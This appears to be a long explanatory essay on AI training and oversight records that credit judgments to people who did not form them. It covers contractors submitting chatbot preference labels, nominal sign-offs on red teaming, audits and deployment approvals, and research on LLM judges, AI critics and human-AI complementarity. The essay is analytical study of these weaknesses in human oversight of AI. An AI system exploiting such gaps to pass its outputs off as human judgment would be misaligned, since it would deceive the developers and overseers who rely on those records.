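# Human judgments in AI development that the credited human did not make

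## What it means for the credited human not to have judged

AI developers rely partly on human judgments to train and release their models. Their records credit each judgment to a person, whether by name, signature or account number, or only with the label "human-annotated". Sometimes that person did not make the judgment. For example, a data company might pay a contractor to compare two chatbot answers and mark the better one. If the contractor asks another chatbot which is better and submits its choice, the developer receives a row of data recording that a human preferred answer A, although no human did. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors for work on OpenAI's models, removes those it catches using AI. It told Cox (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026) that it hires people for their "expertise and judgement", neither of which the contractor in this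 example supplied.

The credited judge is the person to whom a record attributes a judgment. A substitution occurs when someone or something else formed that judgment. Both terms apply to data labelling, and also to attacking a new model to find its faults, checking the tests a company ran on it, and approving its release.

### From a preference label to a trained model

The contractor's choice is a preference label, a record of which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Developers use such labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. It then collects preference labels and trains a reward model on them to predict which responses raters favour.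 Finally, it trains the first model further to maximise the reward model's scores.

In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) describes an OpenAI project in which contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Developers often get ratings through an outside vendor. In Lambert's account of a typical contract, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches over about six weeks. The training team receives the batches but does not watch the raters read.

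The reward model turns these comparisons into numbers. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, r, for a response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give A a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives it about 0.73, and a two-point lead about 0.88. For each labelled pair, the training program computes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice, and adjusts the model to make the penalty smaller. If the reward model already puts A two points ahead, a label for A gives a penalty of about 0.13, while a label for B gives about 2.13 and pushes the gap to change about seven times as strongly. Labels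 that contradict what the reward model has learned so far therefore have the most influence, whether they come from a person who disagrees thoughtfully or from a chatbot with unusual preferences.

Neither the formula nor the penalty has a term for who made the choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the score as representing "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". If some of the labels came from a chatbot, the reward model has learned partly from the chatbot.

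In the final step, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. Raters take no part in this step. The reward model scores answers in their place, and none of them saw those answers, so a label affects far more than the pair of answers it was about.

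Developers can also openly replace the rater with an LLM judge, a large language model that scores, ranks or grades outputs. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two answers, with instructions to ignore their order and length and to finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. The contractor did more or less the same thing. The developer could have run that comparison itself more cheaply, but it was paying for human preference data, which Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat as a competitive moat.

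The contractor's label may still be good, because a wrong credit and a wrong label are separate faults, and a dataset can have either without the other. The chatbot may well have picked the answer a careful person would have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth. Raters produce them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree.

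### Red teaming, audits and approvals

In the other three places, there are far fewer judgments and each one matters more. They usually end in a sign-off, a recorded statement by a responsible person that the work was reviewed and may proceed.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Testers act as attackers, trying to get harmful or otherwise unwanted output from the model, and they have to judge which outputs count as failures and how serious each one is. The testers may be dedicated staff or outside specialists, but Zhang's *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also lists outsourcing firms and crowd-sourced gig workers. The person who then signs for the findings as a whole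 may never have met the testers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation operating it. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance about them. An auditor of a safety test would therefore ask whether the developer ran the test as described, whether the grader (often an LLM judge) marked the answers correctly, and whether the published score follows from the marks. The paper also proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI developers. At the higher levels, auditors take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and verify more claims directly. An audit report that states its level thus gives readers some idea of how much the auditor examined and how much the auditor took on trust,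 whereas preference labels come with no such information.

Deployment approval is the decision that a model may be used, either by the company's own staff or by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal and public use as separate stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group can recommend approving deployment, evaluating the model further or strengthening protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The framework was still in use in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

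Each person or group in that chain judges from the work of the one below. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which draws on automated evaluations, expert red teaming and outside consultations. The company also writes down its justification for accepting whatever risk remains. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* records that when the board's committee looked at the launch of an earlier model, o1, it reviewed the criteria for fitness and the results of the safety evaluations. Board members aren't expected to reread the transcripts, so an error or a false credit near the bottom of the chain can reach them without their having a chance to notice it.

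Outsiders know much more about the labels than about the sign-offs. Textbooks cover the mathematics of reward models, and contractors have shown reporters their instructions. The public knows about sign-offs mostly from the companies' own descriptions of their procedures, and *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the details of how developers evaluate and safeguard their systems "largely opaque" to outside parties.

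### What a name on a judgment can mean

A reader who sees a person's name on a judgment may assume that the person formed it, endorses it, or answers for it. Often only some of these are true. For example, a minister answers for a decision that an official made without asking, and an editor endorses a referee's verdict on a manuscript.

Forming a judgment means looking at the evidence and reaching a verdict, and a preference label offers little else. The buyer wants a human reaction to two pieces of text and has little use for the rater's willingness to defend it later. No one will ask an anonymous rater to justify a single row in a very large dataset.

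Endorsing a judgment requires less than forming one. The person has to understand the verdict and the reasons for it well enough to accept it as their own, no matter who reached it first. A head of red teaming who reads the testers' findings, queries two of them and signs off on the rest has endorsed many judgments but formed very few.

Answering for a judgment means bearing the consequences if it is wrong, which requires no insight into the matter. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally rising to "safety cases", which are evidence-based arguments about risk. A Chinese news report on the proposal, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, each with a veto, and that the managers in charge of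 the run should answer for it in their performance reviews. Deciding whether to veto requires a judgment, but a manager who had formed none would be held just as accountable in the performance review. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for compliance in the United States and the European Union, and a company can be fined even though it cannot itself read a transcript.

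Some arrangements seem intended to secure a particular person's attention. Fortune (2025) reported that when California and Delaware regulators agreed to OpenAI's new corporate structure, they made oversight by Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the board's safety committee, a key part of the agreements. It would be strange to read that condition as met if Kolter only signed conclusions he had not considered.

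### How the credit goes wrong

A credit can be wrong in four ways. For contrast, the table also includes disclosed AI assistance, where the credit is correct. The table's examples are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Kind | Who formed the judgment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution by another person | Someone other than the credited judge | Red teaming: a biologist's name stands on severity ratings that a subcontractor's junior tester assigned |
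| Substitution by AI | An AI system | Preference labels: a contractor submits a chatbot's choice |
| Undisclosed AI assistance | The credited judge, after seeing AI output that the record omits | Evaluation audit: an auditor reads a model's summary of the test transcripts, agrees with it, and reports a manual review |
| Nominal review | Other people, if anyone; the credited judge only approved | Deployment approval: a vice president approves a safety case without opening it |
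| Disclosed AI assistance | The credited judge, after seeing AI output that the record lists | Red teaming: a tool drafts attacks, a tester grades the results, and the report describes the split |

The credited human can also be replaced by another person, with no AI involved. If a contractor lends an account to a cousin, the buyer still gets a human preference, but not from the person they were promised. How much that matters depends on what the buyer was relying on. It may matter very little for a question about everyday tone, but it matters more for a question about nerve agents, where the buyer wanted the credited person's expertise.

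Substitution by AI is harder to distinguish from undisclosed assistance. The difference is whether the credited judge would have overruled the machine. A rater who reads both answers, asks a chatbot for its opinion and is prepared to reject it has made an AI-assisted judgment, while a rater who would have submitted the chatbot's choice whatever it was has only passed it on. The two may submit identical labels, and the same person can shift from the first practice to the second in an afternoon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong, encourages this shift. Zhang raises a related worry that over-reliance on automation in red teaming can diminish the testers' agency.

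It is also unclear how much help counts as assistance. One document that Cox obtained forbids contractors who review other contractors' work from using any AI, "including Grammarly and AI translation". A grammar checker does not choose between two answers for the reviewer, but a translation might in effect do so if it smooths out an awkward sentence that would have decided the reviewer's choice.

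In a nominal review, the credited judge has not examined the work closely enough to be able to reject it for cause. Many honest approvals come close to this, as when a busy manager reads the summary and trusts the team. It also happens in data labelling, where one rater told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention to the responses and chose at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal pressure on safety teams to give "premature sign-off" so that a launch stays on schedule. That is a related but slightly different fault, because a reviewer under such pressure may have looked very closely at evidence that was not yet complete.

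Disclosing a tool's part in a judgment changes the record of how the judgment was made. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) sets out a scheme for red teaming that assigns each activity in an audit to an automated, augmented or reserved role. If testers followed such a scheme and documented it, they would have the beginnings of a provenance record, which shows who or what produced each part of a judgment, from what evidence and with what tools. Readers could then decide how far to trust the result. Disclosure would not improve the judgment itself, because automation bias can affect testers just as easily when they declare the tool.

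### What is in dispute

One view is that the named human must form the judgment, because the label or sign-off was meant to record a human verdict. A second view is that judging with AI help is acceptable and often produces better judgments than a tired person working alone. A third is that a signature makes the signer responsible for the judgment but doesn't mean they formed it. Which view is most persuasive depends heavily on how often the credited person did not judge, what biases enter when that happens, and whether anyone can detect it afterwards.

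## The view that the named human must form the judgment

Companies that sell human judgment write this view into their contracts. Researchers have long bought small pieces of human work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose *Participation Agreement* requires workers to use their "human intelligence and independent judgment" rather than automated methods. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* bans contractors whose work goes to AI laboratories from using language models, even to correct grammar. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit" contractors from using LLMs to complete projects.

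Many researchers want the named human to form the judgment. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, found crowd workers using language models to write summaries, and called for new ways to ensure that "human data remain human". People who hold this view regard a label that a contractor copied from a chatbot as defective, even if the contractor would have picked the same answer unaided. Their four arguments for this support rather different conclusions.

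### The human response is what is being measured

An experiment tested whether 34 people who grew up speaking Spanish and English say *el* or *la* before an English noun in a Spanish sentence. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, repeated it with the model GPT-4o-mini in their place. For nouns like "movie", whose Spanish translation (*película*) is feminine, the bilinguals chose the feminine article 55% of the time and the model chose it 88% of the time. Ferrazzo reports that the model "outperforms human informants". But the original experiment was meant to find out what bilinguals do, and a linguist who relied on the model's 88% would overestimate how often they choose the feminine article for these nouns.

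Preference labels are similar when a developer wants to know which answers people like. A good imitation may predict those preferences, but the people themselves haven't expressed them. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, accept that LLM answers are sometimes more accurate than human ones, but think widespread use of LLMs conflicts with the goal of gathering "diverse and authentic human opinions". An imitation can also go out of date. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that language models encode the norms and attitudes in their training data at one point in time, while the people they imitate may change their minds.

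How widely this argument applies depends on what the developer wants from its raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under "evidence", they supply information, either about facts or about what a community believes. Under "authority", their choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have found the right answer. Coyne compares raters in this last role to a "mini-legislature". A program that correctly predicted every vote in a legislature still could not pass a law, so the case for real people is very strong in this role. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, adds that even as models improve, replacing people's participation with simulations can deprive marginalised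 communities of the chance to shape decisions that affect them.

Few commercial labelling projects resemble a legislature, however. In Coyne's account, raters have that kind of authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer in some sense agrees to be bound by them. A lone rater does not meet these conditions, and specialists recruited for their expertise are not a representative sample. Coyne also quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers tested prospective labellers partly on how often their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. If a rater's job is to guess what the developer would say, the project is not measuring the rater's own reaction, and a chatbot that guesses more accurately than the rater does the job better.

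Another worry is that the human response may not be worth measuring. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) discusses "non-attitudes", which are answers that people produce on the spot about matters on which they have no settled view. A person who gives such an answer has fully met the contract's requirement to form the judgment, but the answer reveals no preference. Having a chatbot answer instead wouldn't help, because there is no preference for it to report, so the developer would need to ask a better question.

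### Human judgments are the reference for testing LLM judges

Developers who want to replace raters with an LLM judge need to check that it can do the work. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) describes the usual method. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item, combine them into a single "gold" label, and count how often the judge agrees with it. They take high agreement as a sign that the judge performs well. The check is informative only if the gold labels came from somewhere other than the judge.

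Consider a judge that agrees with real people 70% of the time. Now suppose that raters copied 20% of the "human" labels from a similar model, which the judge matches 95% of the time, and that the copied items are otherwise typical. Measured agreement is then:

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 95% = 56% + 19% = 75%

The judge's score has risen five points, although the judge is no better. The error can also change which judge a developer picks. Another judge that agrees with real people 73% of the time, but with the copied model only 75% of the time, would score 73.4%. The developer would choose the first judge, even though the second agrees with people more often.

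Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured an effect of this kind. They gave crowd workers 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York and asked which themes each one contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the result using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against workers who had no help and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions and were free to reject them. The score for Meta's Llama model rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

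Part of that rise could reflect better labels, if the suggestions reminded workers of themes they would have missed. The score can't show how much, because it would also rise if the suggestions had simply pulled the labels towards the model. These workers still made the decisions themselves, with AI help, so outright copying would presumably raise the score further. Copying from a different model would apparently inflate scores too, since the paper reports that Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against those of unaided people.

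Researchers who evaluate search engines have debated this for longer than most. The main concern in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) was that "LLMs are not people", but the paper also asked whether separating machine judgments from human ones is "just a distinction without a difference" if no one can tell them apart. Clarke and Dietz (2024) answer in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that there is a difference, and that human judgments are "privileged precisely because they *are* created by humans".

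They support this with a simulation. They used Umbrela, an LLM tool that grades how relevant a passage is to a query, to reorder the results of each search system entered in a 2024 competition. They then scored the reordered results once with Umbrela's grades and once with human grades. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades. The top five systems tended to rank in opposite orders under the two sets of grades. The human grades covered only 27 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. Reordering with Umbrela did improve the results by human standards, but its grades were a misleading measure of the systems that used it.

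Copied labels are not acceptable just because they are probably correct. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a correct label can still be useless for validation, depending on how someone obtained it. A stronger objection is that human labels are not the truth either. Where raters disagree on principle there may be no gold label at all, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* found that standard validation could select a judge that performed as much as 34% worse than one selected by better methods. That is a good reason to collect and combine human ratings differently, but not to accept copied ones, because the circularity argument only requires the reference to be independent of the judge, not infallible.

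### Several raters are hired for several views

A developer that pays three people to label the same pair of answers wants three views. If two of them ask the same chatbot, the developer gets three labels but only two views, and when all three agree it will be more confident than it should be. Zhang and colleagues model this by letting each worker answer either from careful thought, which takes effort, or from a low-effort signal, such as a chatbot's reply. Different workers' low-effort signals may agree closely even if the workers have never met. Systems that score raters by how well they agree with their peers can therefore reward the people who copied.

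Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the figure for ten judges at about three and a half.

A buyer who thinks the model is the better labeller still has a reason to want labels from people who work independently of it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had crowd workers and GPT-4 sort sentence segments from scientific abstracts into five categories. GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time, and the best result from the crowd alone was 81.5%. The best method of combining their labels reached 87.5%, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. If the workers had secretly used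 GPT-4, their labels would have added very little. These figures are old for this field, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the model's age.

This argument supports a slightly different conclusion from the one the contracts enforce. It requires the judgments to come from separate minds, but not from the named contractors. A contractor's cousin could form the judgments instead, as long as the cousin was not also labelling for someone else.

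### The buyer pays for one thing and gets another

A worker who copies an answer from a language model charges the price of human work for something that, as Veselovsky and colleagues note, the buyer could have got directly from the model. Handshake suspends payment for work it suspects, and rejects the work if it concludes that the contractor used an LLM. It also requires contractors to keep their drafts and notes for at least 90 days, and gives trust with its "partner labs" as one reason for its rules. The worker has cheated the buyer even if the label is good, just as a restaurant that sells farmed salmon as wild has cheated its customers even if they enjoyed it.

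In this form the argument is hard to dispute, but it is narrow because it depends entirely on what the seller promised. Handshake's policy allows AI tools that the company has authorised in writing. If the buyer knows and agrees, no one has been deceived, and any remaining objection has to come from one of the other arguments. Vendors also have a commercial interest in the idea that human judgment is special, since they sell it.

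Buyers can mislead people too. Coyne describes developers who present their raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping much of the control, and calls this "responsibility laundering". The public would then have a false idea of whose judgment shaped the model, even if humans had made every judgment.

### Careless people and accurate models

The most obvious objection is that real human labels are often poor. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random also admitted to sometimes sabotaging the training by picking the worst response. It seems odd to insist on human judgment if people judge this way.

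Holders of the view can reply that carelessness and copying do different damage. Suppose 55% of people prefer answers in style A to answers in style B. If a fifth of the labels are random, A's share falls to 54%. If a fifth of the raters deliberately choose the answer they like less, it falls to 53%. In both cases, a reward model trained on enough labels still learns that people prefer A, but underestimates how strongly. If a fifth of the raters instead copy a chatbot that always picks B, A's share falls to 44% and the reward model learns the opposite of what people want. Independent errors tend to average out as labels accumulate, but correlated errors do not, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows for votes among AI agents.

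Carelessness and copying also have opposite effects on a validation score. The table uses the earlier example of the judge that agrees with real people 70% of the time, and assumes that each item has two possible answers.

| Share of labels that are not real judgments | Measured agreement if raters copied a similar model | Measured agreement if raters chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
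| 10% | 72.5% | 68% |
| 20% | 75% | 66% |
| 40% | 80% | 62% |

Random labels make the judge look worse than it is, so a developer may waste money improving it or keep paying people the judge could have replaced. If the labels are copied, the developer may rely on the judge when they shouldn't, because it looks better than it is.

The reply has limits. People share errors too, for instance when they all misread a confusing instruction, and collecting more labels will not remove those errors. The amount of error also matters, since a dataset in which half the labels are random may be less useful than one copied from a model that is wrong about one item in fifty.

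A more serious objection is that the best current models may do the work as well as careful people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took text-classification tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage is about taxes. The three, all PhD students, classified the texts themselves, using the same written instructions they gave to 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed with one another most, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. On both sets,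 the crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

Models and people also had difficulty with the same texts. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. Clearer instructions for one task raised the students' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 and brought several models close to that level. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is "little empirical basis" for preferring attentive human coders on quality alone, and they reject the presumption that the human label should take precedence whenever a person and a model differ.

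They are probably right about such tasks, although the students had no training or practice, so an experienced team might have set a higher standard. But the experiment also shows why researchers still need people who work without a model's help. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for the crowd workers and screened for bots, because otherwise they might have been comparing models with models. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, but establishing this still required a manually labelled set of texts.

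### Where the view fits badly

The view is weakest where a rater applies someone else's rule or reports a fact that others can check. In those tasks the rater's reaction is only a means to the right answer, and a buyer who knows about the model and has checked it against a separate human sample has little reason to object. Insisting on human labels can do harm if models are better than people at the task. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) observes that a system better than its reference labels will get a less than perfect score, because each label mistake it corrects counts as an error. The paper uses this to argue against machine-made references, which would cap every later system at the level of the machine that made them. The same reasoning applies to human references once a system is better than the humans.

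The view fits some sign-offs better than others. A red-teamer who rates the severity of an output against company policy is applying a rule, but one who says whether an output is demeaning to a group they belong to is giving a response that a model could only imitate. The circularity argument applies well to audits, because an auditor who checks an LLM grader by asking the same LLM has checked very little. The view is harder to apply to deployment approvals. An approval isn't a measurement of how a vice president reacts to a safety case, and usually no later test uses it as the reference. The argument from deception still holds if the company has said that a particular person reviewed the evidence. None of the experiments described here involved a sign-off, so there is no equivalent of Schroeder and colleagues' figures to show how much distortion would result from an approval that the named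 person gave without forming the judgment.

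## The view that judgment with AI help is acceptable or better

A capable person with plenty of time can still miss errors in a model's answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers to review code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. Language models still caught many more of the bugs that other contractors had planted than these reviewers did.

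People who hold the second view conclude from results like this that if raters judge better after reading a model's critique, a rule against reading it makes the labels worse. The case gets stronger as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler, which makes the comparisons harder for raters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) also write, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that the volume of code from AI systems "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight".

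The view includes the modest claim that people judge better with AI help than without it, and the more ambitious claim that people and AI together judge better than the AI alone. Someone who cares only about right answers needs the second claim too, to justify keeping the human rater. If the AI judges better alone, the reason for using it to help the rater is also a reason to remove the rater.

### How assisted labelling works

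In McAleese and colleagues' set-up, the contractor sees a user's question, ChatGPT's code, and a draft critique already in the response box. The draft, written by a critic model, quotes several lines of the code and comments on each. One comment is that a check meant to keep users inside a folder will fail if another folder has a similar name. The contractor compares each comment with the code, deletes those that are wrong or trivial, rewords others, and adds any problems the model missed. In ordinary labelling, the contractor would then score the answer or pick the better of two.

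Contractors in the study often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but edited or added comments less often. The deletions are some evidence that the contractors were judging, since people who only wanted to pass on the AI's comments would have had no reason to delete any.

### The CriticGPT study

The critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find faults in ChatGPT's answers. The study is no longer recent, but it is still the best-documented example of a developer adding AI help to its own labelling work.

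To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew what the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic through RLHF.

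Contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, covered all the serious problems, and included invented problems or petty complaints. On planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time, but the paper's abstract says the comparison was with human critiques, while OpenAI's announcement says it was with ChatGPT's.

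OpenAI reports that when contractors worked with CriticGPT to write critiques, a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. They still had more than critiques by people working alone, so the contractors had removed only some of CriticGPT's mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a problem that isn't there.

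Because of the cost, the researchers did not compare a model trained on assisted labels with one trained on unaided labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic might introduce consistent new biases that make training worse. The code samples were also short, and the researchers noted that these samples did not represent the agents they expected in the future.

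### When people and AI together beat both

Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together make better judgments than either does alone. This requires the two to make different mistakes, and someone needs a way to tell which answer to use.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) achieved complementarity on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, each with a reference verdict from high-quality human raters. An AI rater that searched the web was correct on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of paid online workers was correct on 80.6%.

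The AI rater checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of its verdicts that agreed as a measure of confidence. Where confidence was 62% or lower, they took the workers' verdict instead. This applied to 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. The overall gain follows from those figures:

280 × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 30 more correct verdicts

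30 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Combined accuracy was 89.3% when workers saw nothing from the AI. It reached 91.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict.

The true gains may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off for working well on these same sentences, and the workers who had help took part later, when some had already practised the task. In a fairer comparison between separate groups working over the same period, the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a later round with more practised workers, the AI and unaided people together reached 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped in that round, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

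Rishub Jain also led two follow-up studies that covered more kinds of task, with less encouraging results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. The model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%, a gain the study could not distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions those were. On the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, combinations using individual people's answers beat both people and the model, but combinations using majority votes showed no significant advantage.

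Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks closer to the work of overseeing AI, such as spotting unsafe plans and lies. Across 3,957 questions, three-person panels were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The panels were right on 12.7% of questions where Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to take would have reached 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, model and method, even the researchers' best rule for each, used to choose between the human and AI answers, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

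They also helped people directly by showing them up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but this hid a large shift. Converting their percentages to counts per thousand questions makes the shift easier to see.

| Per 1,000 questions | Correct without help | Correct with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
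| Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| All questions | 625 | 617 |

With help, people got more of the questions that were easy for Sonnet right, but corrected far fewer of its mistakes. With a second method, in which Gemini split each question into smaller tasks, people were 64.5% accurate, slightly better than both unaided people and Gemini alone, but they again corrected fewer mistakes than without help. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences.

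An earlier experiment supports the modest claim but not the ambitious one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to a chatbot and 71% afterwards, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Someone who wanted only correct answers would therefore have done better to use the chatbot's answers.

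Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. This works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, so the advantage should shrink as models learn more. They cite a review of 106 experiments that fits this explanation. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better than both when the person was the better judge. Jain and colleagues succeeded largely by finding 280 sentences that people still judged better than the AI did.

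### Openly declared AI feedback

Some developers openly replace part of the human labelling with AI labelling. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF, except that a language model supplies preference labels. The best-known example is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes a list of principles, and a model criticises and revises its own answers against them. Then a model picks which of two answers fits a principle better, and those choices help train a reward model. Anthropic used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

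When developers openly use AI raters, the record does not credit the AI's choices to a person, so this is not substitution. Anthropic, for example, put "AI Feedback" in the title of its paper. People are still involved. Jain and colleagues point out that someone has to write the principles the raters apply. Developers may also use human judgments to train and test the raters.

Disclosure also changes what a developer can do with the labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more in their answers. A developer who knows which model did the labelling can therefore look for one that differs from the model being trained. If contractors secretly copy from a chatbot, the developer can't do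 this and may unknowingly train a model on its own answers.

AI labellers can receive help as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers better when it sees a critic's stance or argument than when it sees only the answer. As the title states, debate helps, but labels from AI judges still can't support a claim about what people prefer.

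### Questions without an answer key

Every accuracy figure above depends on someone knowing the right answer. Shi and colleagues used a dataset only if at least 90% of its reference answers were correct. Many judgments in AI development have no such reference answers, such as which of two essays is better or whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable.

In another part of the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked a contractor to review the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without a critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers by a similar amount.

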